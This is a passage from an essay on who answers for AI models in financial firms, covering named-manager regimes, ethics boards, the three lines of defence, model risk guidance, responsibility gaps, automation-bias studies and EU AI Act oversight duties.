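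Better accuracy is a good reason to reconsider a pause. But the 2019 board publicly explained why it objected, and without an equally clear explanation of what changed, outsiders cannot tell whether Axon addressed the board's objection or only turned to a different panel.

### Google's council and Meta's Oversight Board

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council failed much faster. Google announced the eight-member council in 2019 and planned four meetings a year and a published summary of the discussions. Employees petitioned for the removal of two members whose appointments were controversial. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it.

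The council never had time to advise Google, so its failure is evidence about appointments but not much evidence about whether such panels can improve decisions. It shows how easily a company can end a panel it created. Buckley and colleagues also cite a *Wall Street Journal* report from the same month that Google had disbanded another AI review board after disagreements.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, has much stronger protection. Meta funds a trust several years in advance, and the trust pays for a separate company that contracts with the members. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, the board had 22 members and an annual budget of $20 million. It was the only ethics board they knew of that could make binding decisions.

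The board also publishes its decisions with reasons, so outsiders can check whether Meta complied. But it mostly rules on whether particular posts should stay up, and a post doesn't change while the board considers it. A committee that reviewed a credit model would have to judge thousands of future decisions by a system that its supplier may update. Few regulated firms would pay for a board on the scale of Meta's, although a panel shared between firms could use a similar trust and publish its reasons.

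### Whether a committee spreads the blame

A review committee could give the named manager the excuse that the regime is meant to remove. If a dozen experts approved the model, the manager can claim to have followed the proper process, and each expert can say that the others agreed. Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect an ethics board to do it for them.

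Buckley and colleagues say that committees are there to "augment decision-making" and should not reduce the ultimate responsibility of management and the board. This is clear enough as a legal rule, and it fits the SMCR. The FCA has said the regime is not intended to subvert collective decision-making, so managers can decide things together and still answer for their own part. Whether the rule works depends on what happens when the committee or the manager gets something wrong.

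Suppose first that the lender's committee gives bad advice. It recommends the phone-based model after seeing only the vendor's overall accuracy figures, and nobody asks about people who leave their phones off for a day. The head of consumer lending follows the recommendation, and the lender wrongly refuses loans to some of those people.

The recommendation is evidence in the manager's favour, but probably not strong evidence. The manager could have seen from the committee's papers that it had not compared groups of customers, and from their own data map how much the score depended on daily phone use. Relying on the committee would then look much like Carlos Abarca's reliance on his supplier's letter at TSB. The manager's position would be worse if they had withheld complaints or test results from the committee.

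The answer changes if the committee asked for the right tests but its statistician made a subtle mistake that the manager could not have caught. The manager probably took reasonable steps, so perhaps no individual would answer to the regulator for the refusals. The objection is correct about this case, but the result would be much the same if the manager's own staff had made the mistake. Abolishing the committee would not ensure that an individual answers for such mistakes, and it would remove one chance to catch them.

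Now suppose the committee gives good advice. It tells the manager not to launch until the lender has compared pairs of applicants who differ only in whether they use their phones on Saturdays. The manager launches anyway to meet a sales target. The minutes would show that the committee had identified the risk and proposed an inexpensive check, and that the manager had refused it. Regulators seldom get such direct evidence, and in this case the committee would make it easier to establish the manager's responsibility.

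Axon's board had no such mechanism behind it. When the company went beyond a pilot that the board had rejected, members could only protest and resign. At a bank under the SMCR, a manager who overrode a committee like this would have to justify the decision to a regulator that could fine them. Naming a responsible manager can therefore make a committee's advice harder to ignore, even when the committee has no veto.

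A manager can be right to override a committee. The manager might have run a better test than the one the committee asked for, or the committee might have misunderstood the product. A rule that punished every override would effectively give an advisory committee a veto. The regulator should ask whether the manager had good reasons at the time and wrote them down.

Written advice may also change how people behave. A manager who knows that the minutes could become evidence may consult the committee late, ask it only narrow questions or prefer a conversation to a memo. The firm can limit this by deciding in advance which systems must go to the committee and what information it must receive. Members who object to everything to protect themselves are harder to deal with. Managers would then routinely override the committee, and a serious warning would be hard to tell from the rest.

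The rule is weakest when the manager sits on the committee and it decides by consensus, as the finance boards in Hadley and colleagues' study did. The minutes may record an agreement without showing who was persuaded, who gave way and who would have stopped the launch. A firm can avoid this fairly easily by having the committee record its recommendation and any dissent before the manager decides, and having the manager sign a separate decision with reasons.

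## Fitting managers and committees into the three lines of defence

A committee's recommendation and a manager's signed decision add to the checks that most large financial firms already run. Zetzsche and colleagues describe named managers and review committees as "enhancements to the traditional three lines of defence". Whether that description is fair depends on what the three lines already do.

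### The three lines and their 2020 revision

The Institute of Internal Auditors, or IIA, is the international professional body for people who check a firm's controls from inside. It adopted the three lines of defence in a 2013 position paper, according to CPA Québec's *Corporate Governance*. At an insurer, the claims department is in the first line and decides which claims to pay. Risk and compliance staff are in the second line, where they set limits, watch the results and question the department's choices. Internal auditors are in the third line. They examine whether people in the first two lines are doing their jobs, and they report to the board.

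The IIA (2020) later dropped the word "defence" from the name because it thought risk decisions were as much about seizing opportunities as about protection. Its other changes matter more for AI. The lines now describe roles rather than departments, and one team or even one person can hold both first-line and second-line roles. The roles also operate at the same time, so a risk officer can object before the claims department has finished.

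According to the IIA, risk staff are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to, because their support and challenge are part of how management makes decisions. Internal auditors are independent only as long as they stay out of management's decisions. If the head of audit has recently run some of the compliance work, the board needs a qualified outsider to check that work.

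### What a named manager and a committee add

A manager-responsibility regime attaches personal liability to someone who already works in one of the three lines, rather than creating a fourth. Under the IIA's model, managers answer to the board, and the board answers to the people whose interests the firm serves. The regime also makes named managers answer directly to the regulator, which can fine the head of claims, for example, even if the board is satisfied with their work.

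A manager's line of defence depends on the job. A head of claims who answers for a claims model is in the first line, and a chief risk officer who answers for the firm's rules on models is in the second. The SMCR also covers the head of internal audit, who answers for the audits and not for the model's results.

An internal AI review committee belongs in the second line, where the IIA places expertise, support, monitoring and challenge on risk. Giving the committee a veto would make it more clearly part of management, because it would be making decisions. A committee of directors belongs with the board. An outside panel is closer to what the IIA calls an external assurance provider, at least if it examines evidence as well as offering opinions. Internal auditors can attend an AI review committee but should not vote, because they could not give the board independent assurance about models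 they had helped approve.

"Enhancements" is therefore a fair word for both measures. Naming a manager gives one person more to lose, while a committee adds knowledge that the risk department may lack, such as how a delayed payment affects a family. An internal committee adds little independence, even though Buckley and colleagues call the committees they propose independent.

### The rules on model risk

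Firms apply the three lines to individual models through model risk management, the rules and routines they use to inventory, validate, approve and monitor models. Validators, ideally people who did not build the model, test whether it works as intended and where it fails.

SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011, was the main American text for fifteen years. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew several older documents, including its 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

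SR 26-2 keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means criticism from objective experts who have the knowledge, independence and standing to get a model changed. The regulators expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The guidance covers ordinary machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

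The regulators planned to ask banks for information about those systems. Meanwhile, the OCC suggested that banks might consider using them more for material financial decisions, but warned that methods for validating them were still developing, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", its new term for AI. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems missing from SR 26-2. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may identify accountable executives and require approval at important stages, but the framework creates no requirements for banks.

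The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023, updated by August 2026) sets out Britain's model risk principles for banks and puts a senior manager in charge of the overall framework. Firms had read an earlier draft as making that manager responsible for both first-line and second-line work. According to Deloitte's *From principle to practice*, the PRA removed some of that wording and made clear that a bank could name more than one manager. JD Supra's *The UK's model risk management* notes that the manager must also make sure the bank carries out its plans to fix shortcomings.

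Canada's rules have the broadest scope, as *Guideline E-23*, from the financial supervisor OSFI, applies to insurers as well as banks. According to Austin and Ariganello's *New E-23 Model Risk Management Guidelines* (2026), it replaces a 2017 version for deposit-takers. Firms asked for a narrower definition of a model, but OSFI deliberately kept it broad.

| Rules | Firms covered | Who answers | Generative AI |
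|---|---|---|---|
| UK: SS1/23, from May 2024 | Banks and similar firms that use their own models to calculate required capital | One or more senior managers, for the framework | No separate treatment; AI matters where a firm uses it in a model |
| Canada: E-23, from May 2027 | All federally regulated financial institutions | Senior management, with an owner, reviewer and approver for each model | Not excluded; the broad definition of a model can cover it |
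| US: SR 26-2, from April 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Whoever the bank assigns | Excluded |
| US: OCC examiner framework, from November 2026 | Banks the OCC supervises | Accountable executives, if the bank appoints them | Main subject |

The American split is hard to justify by risk. Interagency guidance covers a conventional credit score, but for an agent that arranges the loan there is only a list of points for examiners to consider. The OCC's own framework suggests a better dividing line, because it classifies systems by what could go wrong. A simple agent that can move money may therefore need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

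### An insurer's claims model, from proposal to retirement

E-23 is the most useful of these rules for following a single model, because it covers insurers and separates the people who own, build, review, approve and use a model. Suppose a British home insurer adopts those roles, and its head of claims is a senior manager under the SMCR. The insurer wants a model that reads claim forms, repair estimates and photographs of damage. The model will pay simple claims at once, send others to a claims adjuster and refer suspicious ones to fraud investigators. A vendor supplies the part that reads photographs.

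| Stage | Who does the work | What passes on | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Head of claims, as owner; risk staff give a provisional risk rating | Statement of purpose and rating | Head of claims |
| Building | Data scientists and the vendor | Record of data, assumptions, limits and tests | Head of claims |
| Validation | Risk staff who did not build the model | Report with faults and a recommendation | Chief risk officer |
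| Committee review | AI review committee | Written advice, with any dissent | The committee, if it has a veto |
| Approval | Model risk committee, chaired by the chief risk officer | Signed approval with conditions | The model risk committee, or the head of claims by refusing to launch |
| Launch | Technology staff | Version record, live test results and fallback plan | Head of operations or head of claims |
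| Monitoring | Claims staff, with risk staff checking the limits | Monthly figures and notices of any breach | Head of claims or chief risk officer |
| Audit | Internal auditors | Report to the board's audit committee | The board, on the auditors' advice |
| Retirement | Head of claims and data scientists | Notice to users and an archived copy | Chief risk officer, if no fallback is ready |

The head of claims first has to state a testable purpose for the model, such as "pay simple claims under £2,000 within a day" rather than "improve claims with AI". The risk rating should account for false fraud referrals, which could leave a family with a flooded kitchen waiting for months. Under E-23, the rating determines how thorough the review is and how senior the approver must be.

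The data scientists train the model on past claims, including those that investigators labelled as fraud. The labels partly reflect whom the investigators chose to look into, which should be documented. The validators then find that the vendor's component often misreads photographs taken in poor light. They recommend approval on condition that the model never refers a claim to investigators because of a photograph alone. E-23 allows a firm to approve a model with known weaknesses if the firm has safeguards against them or can justify using the model anyway.

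The AI review committee asks about people who claim by telephone and cannot send photographs. They would all have to wait for an adjuster, so the committee recommends hiring more adjusters. The model risk committee approves the model with both conditions, and the head of claims signs the decision to launch.

Eight months later the vendor updates its component, and fraud referrals rise from 4% of claims to 7%, above the 6% limit set in the approval. The head of claims turns off the model's fraud referrals, adjusters take over that part of the sorting, and the validators test the new version. Internal auditors later investigate why the update went live without a review and how long the rise went unnoticed. They would not normally repeat the validators' tests, a division of work that SR 26-2 also describes.

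After three years the insurer buys a better model. It keeps the old one for a while as a fallback and tells everyone who uses the old model's results about the change. The pricing team, for example, may have treated fraud referrals as a sign of a risky postcode, so its prices could change for no good reason once the old model's referrals stop.

A warning can get lost at any of these handovers. The validators' finding about poor light might take up two pages of their report and one line of the committee's papers, and be left out of the summary that the approvers read. TSB's board never received its supplier's letter, and something similar could happen here. The head of claims should therefore read the validation report itself. Naming a manager makes one person answerable for passing on the warning. E-23 doesn't require this, since it lets a unit own a model and a committee approve it.

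### Why one validation ages badly

Under SR 26-2, banks generally validate a model before first using it, and how often they validate it afterward depends partly on how much it changes. If the insurer's vendor updates its component every month, the original validation report covers only one of the twelve versions used over the year. Suppose, for illustration, that each update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault. The chance that at least one of the eleven later updates introduces one is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%.

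A model can also get worse without any update. A wet winter brings kinds of damage that were rare in the test data, and a jump in building costs makes honest repair estimates look inflated.

E-23 handles this better than an annual review would, because it calls for a new review whenever a model is modified, its data change significantly or it breaches a performance limit. Firms also need processes for models that adjust their own settings. It is hard to decide which changes are large enough to require a review. Suppose the insurer reviews any update that reverses more than 2% of past decisions. Twelve updates that each reverse 1.5% would not trigger a review, but together they could reverse up to 18%. The insurer can prevent this by comparing each new version with both the version it replaces and the last one the validators examined.

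Validators, like a review committee, cannot report fully on every version of a model that changes weekly. They can instead check the insurer's tests and limits for updates, then examine a sample of updates in depth. The OCC's framework also allows the frequency and independence of checks to vary with how fast a system changes. Varying the frequency makes sense, but making checks less independent because a model changes quickly seems unwise, since rapid change gives its developers more chances to miss their own mistakes.

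In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, Mills (2026) expects firms to extend model risk management to more complex AI. The inventory that E-23 requires records each significant model's version, launch date, reviewer, approver and known limits. If firms also kept the old entries, the inventory would help them trace who was accountable for a model as it changed.

### How much another layer adds

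Suppose the developers, the validators and the AI review committee each check the claims model before launch, and each misses 30% of its faults. If the checks are independent, meaning that a fault missed by one is no more likely to be missed by the others, all three miss only 2.7% of faults (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The figures here and below are invented for illustration.

The checks are unlikely to be independent if everyone relies on the vendor's test photographs, hardly any of which show damage in poor light. Suppose 20% of faults cannot show up in those photographs, so every check misses them. If each check also misses 12.5% of the other faults, it still misses 30% overall, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. The share of faults that all three checks miss is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20.2%. That is more than seven times the 2.7% they would miss if they were independent, although each check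 is just as good on its own.

| Number of checks | Faults missed if the checks are independent | If 10% of faults are invisible to every check | If 20% are invisible to every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% | 20.2% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.2% | 20.0% |

Because 20% of faults are invisible in the photographs, a fourth check of the same photographs would catch almost no additional faults. The insurer would gain more from a cruder check that used different information, such as sending adjusters to a random sample of damaged homes. If the visits caught only half of all faults, but were just as likely to catch the invisible ones as the rest, the share of faults that every check missed would fall from 20.2% to 10.1%.

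SR 26-2 warns that shared data, assumptions or methods can make several models fail at once, and Mills raises a similar concern about firms that depend on the same models. People who check a single model can likewise miss the same faults if they rely on the same information. Before setting up an AI review committee, a firm should ask what its members will see that the validators did not. If they see only a summary of the validation report, they will probably find few additional faults.

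### Criticisms of the three lines

Critics found the original model restrictive and thought it isolated departments, according to Advisense's *New Perspective On The Three Lines of Defense* (2020). Trust had also fallen after scandals at organisations that had three clear lines in place. The IIA's revision addresses the complaint about rigidity by letting firms arrange the roles as they see fit. Compliance & Ethics' *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement* welcomed the change, mainly because the 2013 version had placed all compliance work in the second line and overlooked the compliance officer's role in senior management.

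However, the added flexibility makes blurred roles more likely. If the same person runs the claims model and oversees its risks, it is hard to tell who should have objected to it. The IIA replies that the board can give risk staff their own reporting line, as the law requires at some financial firms. Naming a manager also helps, provided the statement of responsibilities makes clear which of the two roles the person holds.

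A risk department can have a clear role and still be too weak to perform it. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades in London in 2012, after it had adopted a new model that roughly halved the estimated risk of the positions. The bank's own 2013 report found that its model reviewers had required only limited testing against past results, and that a spreadsheet behind the model divided by a sum where it should have used an average. SR 11-7 had been in force since April 2011. Reviewers will often face pressure from colleagues who want a model approved quickly, so a design that depends on their resistance needs to support them, even if defenders of the three lines can fairly say that the bank applied them badly. Making the head of the business personally liable could help, by giving that manager a stronger reason to want to hear about problems before the launch.

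False comfort is harder to solve. Directors who see approvals from the business, the risk department and a committee may take them for three separate opinions, even if all three relied on the same vendor's tests. Internal audit should guard against this, but it can be weakened too. In *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, Xiao (2026) reports that risk managers warn the United States is substituting auditors for supervisors, which could compromise independence.

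The legal scholar Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that AI developers also adopt the three lines. He argued that this could expose risks that no team covers, make risk management more effective and help boards oversee executives. In another article he argued that developers of the most advanced systems need internal auditors who report directly to the board and whom whistleblowers can approach. Neither article measures how these arrangements have worked at AI developers.

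Schuett's proposal also matters to firms that buy AI, because their checks often start from the developer's test results. If the insurer's vendor has no risk or audit staff, those results come straight from the people who built the component and want to sell it.

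## Whether a responsible manager keeps a human in control

A firm can name an owner for every model it uses and still have nobody in control of what those models do. An owner is answerable for a model if they have to justify its results to someone who can impose a penalty. They understand it if they know roughly how it will behave and where it will fail, and they control it if they can change what it does in time to prevent harm.

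The head of consumer lending answers to the regulator for the phone-based credit model, but the vendor's engineers understand the model best and only they can retrain it. The head of lending can refuse to use it, limit it to certain applicants or switch it off, but none of these powers makes the model fairer.

A law can make a head of lending answerable for a model without ensuring that they understand it. Buckley and colleagues rely on incentives for that understanding, and expect "a culture of due diligence and explainability" to develop once managers face personal liability. Where it doesn't, they write, the manager and the board remain responsible for any harm. The proposal would therefore hold people responsible even if it failed to put anyone in control of the model.

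### Whether incentives lead to control

For personal liability to produce control, five things have to happen:

1. The manager expects a personal penalty if the system causes a breach.
2. The manager therefore puts real effort into examining the system.
3. The effort gives them enough understanding to recognise a problem.
4. They have the authority and the technical means to fix or stop the system.
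5. They act before the harm has spread far.

Managers who expect a penalty might still put most of their effort into paperwork, because regulators rely largely on records to judge whether a manager took reasonable steps. Extensive records offer some protection even if nobody learned much from compiling them.

Some experimental evidence suggests that incentives make people check AI more carefully. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. In their third experiment, with 450 participants, half received a 20-cent bonus for a correct answer and immediate feedback on whether they were right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, the bonus and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%.

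That is a large improvement, though people still failed to reject most of the faulty advice. A banker whose career is at risk would presumably try harder than someone playing for 20 cents. But the participants also got instant feedback, which bankers don't get, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the money.

A manager who tries to understand a system may still fail, particularly when a vendor won't answer questions. Buckley and colleagues list some methods that depend less on the manager's understanding: internal reports, limits on risk, budgets for code and data, and pay that doesn't reward excessive risk. These methods work through the people who build the system, so they suit a model that the bank's own staff maintain much better than one the bank buys.

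Lack of authority is less of a problem for a senior manager than for the staff who review individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overseers need to be able to override a system without harming their careers by missing a target for the number of cases processed. Few loan officers have that freedom, but a head of lending can usually change the target, which is one of the better arguments for making someone at that level accountable.

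The argument from incentives is therefore fairly convincing for a system built in-house whose failures show up quickly, but much less so for a model bought from a vendor whose failures look like ordinary refusals.

### Blame without control

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning while in use may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that nobody could then justly be blamed, so society would have to give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap".

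Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that AI creates four responsibility gaps. A named manager helps with some of them more than others.

- **Culpability:** harm occurs, but nobody deserves blame for it. Naming a manager gives the regulator someone to pursue, but doesn't make that person blameworthy.
- **Moral accountability:** people who act through a system cannot explain their conduct to those it affects. A manager who answers only to a regulator does little for a rejected applicant.
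- **Public accountability:** institutions cannot explain their decisions to the public or its representatives. A manager who must account to a regulator helps here.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who build and use a system do not recognise, or do not act on, their duty to prevent harm. A statement of responsibilities at least tells one of them what that duty is.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in 2019 that a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little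 practice at flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to how automation had left them unprepared.

In a bank, the obvious candidate for this role is the junior employee who approves the model's refusals. Naming a senior manager is an improvement because it moves the blame towards someone with more power. But the manager could still take the blame for a vendor that withheld information or a board that refused to pay for monitoring. Carlos Abarca does not fit Elish's description well, because he could have asked SABIS for an updated confirmation before TSB switched over.

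An AI system can also weaken a person's judgement even when that person makes the final decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can change what a decision-maker notices and how confident they feel while they remain formally responsible. It adds that oversight should leave the people affected some room to understand and question a decision. A manager could have full control of a credit model and still leave applicants unable to understand or question a decision about them.

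Defenders of the proposal can reply that the manager chose to deploy the system and can switch it off. Someone who knows a system is unpredictable and uses it on customers anyway is responsible for taking that risk, even if they could not foresee the particular harm. This seems to answer Matthias well in most commercial cases, since nobody forces a bank to use a learning model for loans.

Buckley and colleagues illustrate the off switch with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. Users taught it to post offensive messages within a day of its launch in 2016, and Microsoft took it down. IOSCO's 2020 consultation also mentioned a "kill switch", but only in an explanatory note, not in the proposed measure.

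Tay is an easy case because anyone could read what it posted. Loan refusals are private, and each one may look reasonable, so the lender could have a working off switch and not know that it should use it. The reply is also weaker for a manager who took over last month and did not choose the model. Keeping an inherited system running is a choice too, but only once the new manager has had time to examine it.

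If regulators apply the reasonable-steps test faithfully, no individual will be responsible for some harms, so part of Matthias's responsibility gap will remain. If they stretch the test so that someone is always blamed, they create the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. For harm that no manager could have prevented, it seems better to hold the firm liable, because the firm profits from the system and can compensate customers whether or not anyone deserves blame.

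### What happens when people check AI outputs

Many laws rely on a person to check the machine's individual decisions. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He found that the available evidence did not support the assumption that people could do what the policies asked. He also argued that the policies made faulty algorithms look acceptable and moved blame onto front-line staff. Green wanted agencies to show in advance that an algorithm was suitable and that the proposed oversight worked.

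Green's review predates the current generation of AI, but later experiments broadly support its main finding. One of the most relevant concerns lending and hiring. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, worked in three stages:

1. They had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes, and also decide how much of a small loan to pay back.
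2. They trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, while the "fair" ones left them out.
3. In the summer of 2023, they asked 1,411 banking and human resources professionals to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic one.

The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They also showed how much weight each model gave each characteristic.

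The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. With the generic model, which favoured men, they discriminated against women and became less likely to choose Italians. The fair model removed the gender difference but not the nationality bias. A warning and a visible explanation were therefore not enough to stop a discriminatory model from influencing the professionals' choices.

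The professionals often rejected the machine's advice. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice. Participants overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a model.

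Shaw and Nave found a much stronger tendency to go along with AI. Across their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7%, according to Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. A firm that expects reviewers to refer doubtful cases upwards relies on them to notice when they are unsure.

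Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The suggested rating was always right for the first ten, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The simulated AI made far more mistakes than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures are a poor guide to error rates in practice.

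The effort needed to correct an AI also affects how often people do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with the help of suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the mistaken suggestions when a correction took extra work. A lender should expect a similar result if its staff must write a paragraph to overturn a refusal but need only click once to confirm it.

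Other evidence is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, meaning too much reliance on a machine's output, and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker effects or none. A loan officer who knows the local economy might therefore do much better than Shaw and Nave's participants.

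Frequent overriding does not show that oversight is good. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a study of 15 service companies that used job tests, in which managers who overrode the test results more often tended to make worse hires. A firm that wants to know whether its reviewers add anything should give them cases with known errors and count how many they catch. Mixing these cases into ordinary work would give a named manager much better evidence of whether review works than a log of approvals.

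### How many decisions a reviewer can examine

Suppose the credit model refuses 2,000 applications a day, and 100 of those refusals are wrong. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 medical trial that gives a rough guide to the time each check would take. Doctors with access to a language model spent an average of 519 seconds on each written case. A loan file might take more or less time, but a proper check involves similar reading and thought.

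At 519 seconds per refusal, a reviewer could examine about 48 refusals in a seven-hour working day (25,200 seconds), so examining all 2,000 in a day would take 42 reviewers. A single reviewer assigned all of them would have 12.6 seconds for each, enough to read little more than the applicant's name and the model's score.

Even the 42 reviewers would miss many errors. If they rejected the model's mistakes at the rates in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, they would correct between 20 and 42 of the 100 wrong refusals. A single reviewer who properly examined 48 files a day would see two or three wrong refusals and correct at most one. The rates come from reasoning puzzles, so these estimates are only an illustration.

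The reviewer would be even less likely to notice discrimination. If 2% of the refused applicants keep their phones off one day a week, that is 40 people a day, and the reviewer would see about one of them. Only a comparison of approval rates across all applicants would reveal the pattern, and the head of lending has to ask for that comparison. Individual review is still useful because an applicant who complains needs someone with the power to reverse the decision.

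### The Mills Review's five levels

Firms increasingly let AI act without waiting for a person to decide. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the FCA on retail finance, divides AI uses into five levels according to what is left for the human to do. It considers how well the Senior Managers Regime, the part of the SMCR that covers named managers, works at each level.

| Level and human role | What the AI does | How well the regime works |
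|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request, for example by summarising a product's terms | Effectively |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and acts together with a person | Effectively |
| 3. Consultant | Compares options and recommends, while a person guides it and decides | Effectively, though people may need to challenge the output |
| 4. Approver | Prepares actions, such as a transfer, for a person to authorise | Accountability is clear, but oversight becomes harder |
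| 5. Observer | Acts continuously within set limits while a person monitors it | Pressure point: accountability is clear but harder to exercise |

The levels are named for the human's role, so at level 3 the AI leads and the human acts as its consultant. The credit model would be at level 3 if loan officers made the final decision, and at level 5 if it rejected applicants automatically and the bank only watched the results.

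Mills expects firms at level 5 to find it difficult to demonstrate "meaningful human control". Citing Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, he warns of a gap between what an AI system does and the regulator's ability to identify who was really responsible. He thinks clearer guidance, better testing tools and less opaque models could narrow this gap. He recommends that the FCA track how far firms move up the levels and clarify how managers can show they took reasonable steps.

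Mills's favourable verdict on level 3 concerns accountability and offers no reassurance about control. At this level the AI recommends and a person decides. Gaudeul and colleagues and Shaw and Nave tested similar arrangements, and their participants often failed to correct the machine. Mills accepts elsewhere that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much work, lack information or trust the model too readily. A regulator can therefore know which manager answers for a level 3 system even when the staff who decide each case provide little check on it.

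The levels also don't measure how much control a firm has. A level 5 system that can move no more than £50 a day between a customer's own accounts, with every transfer reversible, may be safer than a level 3 system that makes mortgage recommendations that staff almost always accept. At level 5, the manager needs limits the system can't exceed and an alarm that somebody answers. The manager can arrange both in advance, and a regulator can test them.

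### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the overseer's working conditions more directly than the SMCR does. Its main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design and build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system safely.

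Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to monitor the system and suspend its use if there was reason to think the system presented a serious risk. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law, so the Act partly relies on existing controls.

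| | UK Senior Managers Regime | AI Act, Article 14 | AI Act, Article 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | A named manager, as well as the firm | The provider, as a company | The deployer, as an organisation |
| Understanding | Implied by the duty to take reasonable steps | The design must let overseers understand the system's limits | Overseers must have competence and training |
| Power to intervene | Depends on the manager's post | Overseers must be able to override and stop the system | Overseers must have authority, and the firm must suspend use in some cases |

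The British regime can penalize a manager personally but does not require a vendor to build a stop button. The Act requires the button and a person trained to press it, but that person need not be senior, and the Act does not fine them for failing. An Irish bank will eventually be subject to both kinds of rule, because Ireland has its own manager-responsibility regime.

Overseeing a model under the Act is harder than checking its accuracy. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Article 14 also aims to protect fundamental rights. In a hiring case, an overseer should therefore apply EU discrimination law as well as the developer's statistical measure of fairness. Courts decide such questions case by case, so two competent overseers could reasonably disagree about whether a result was unfair. It would then be hard to show that the machine's output had misled either of them.

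The Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. Participants in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, who work mainly for the European Commission's research service, had an explicit warning. The service's summary of the study, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. It recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

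None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the sections of the Act that contain Articles 14 and 26.

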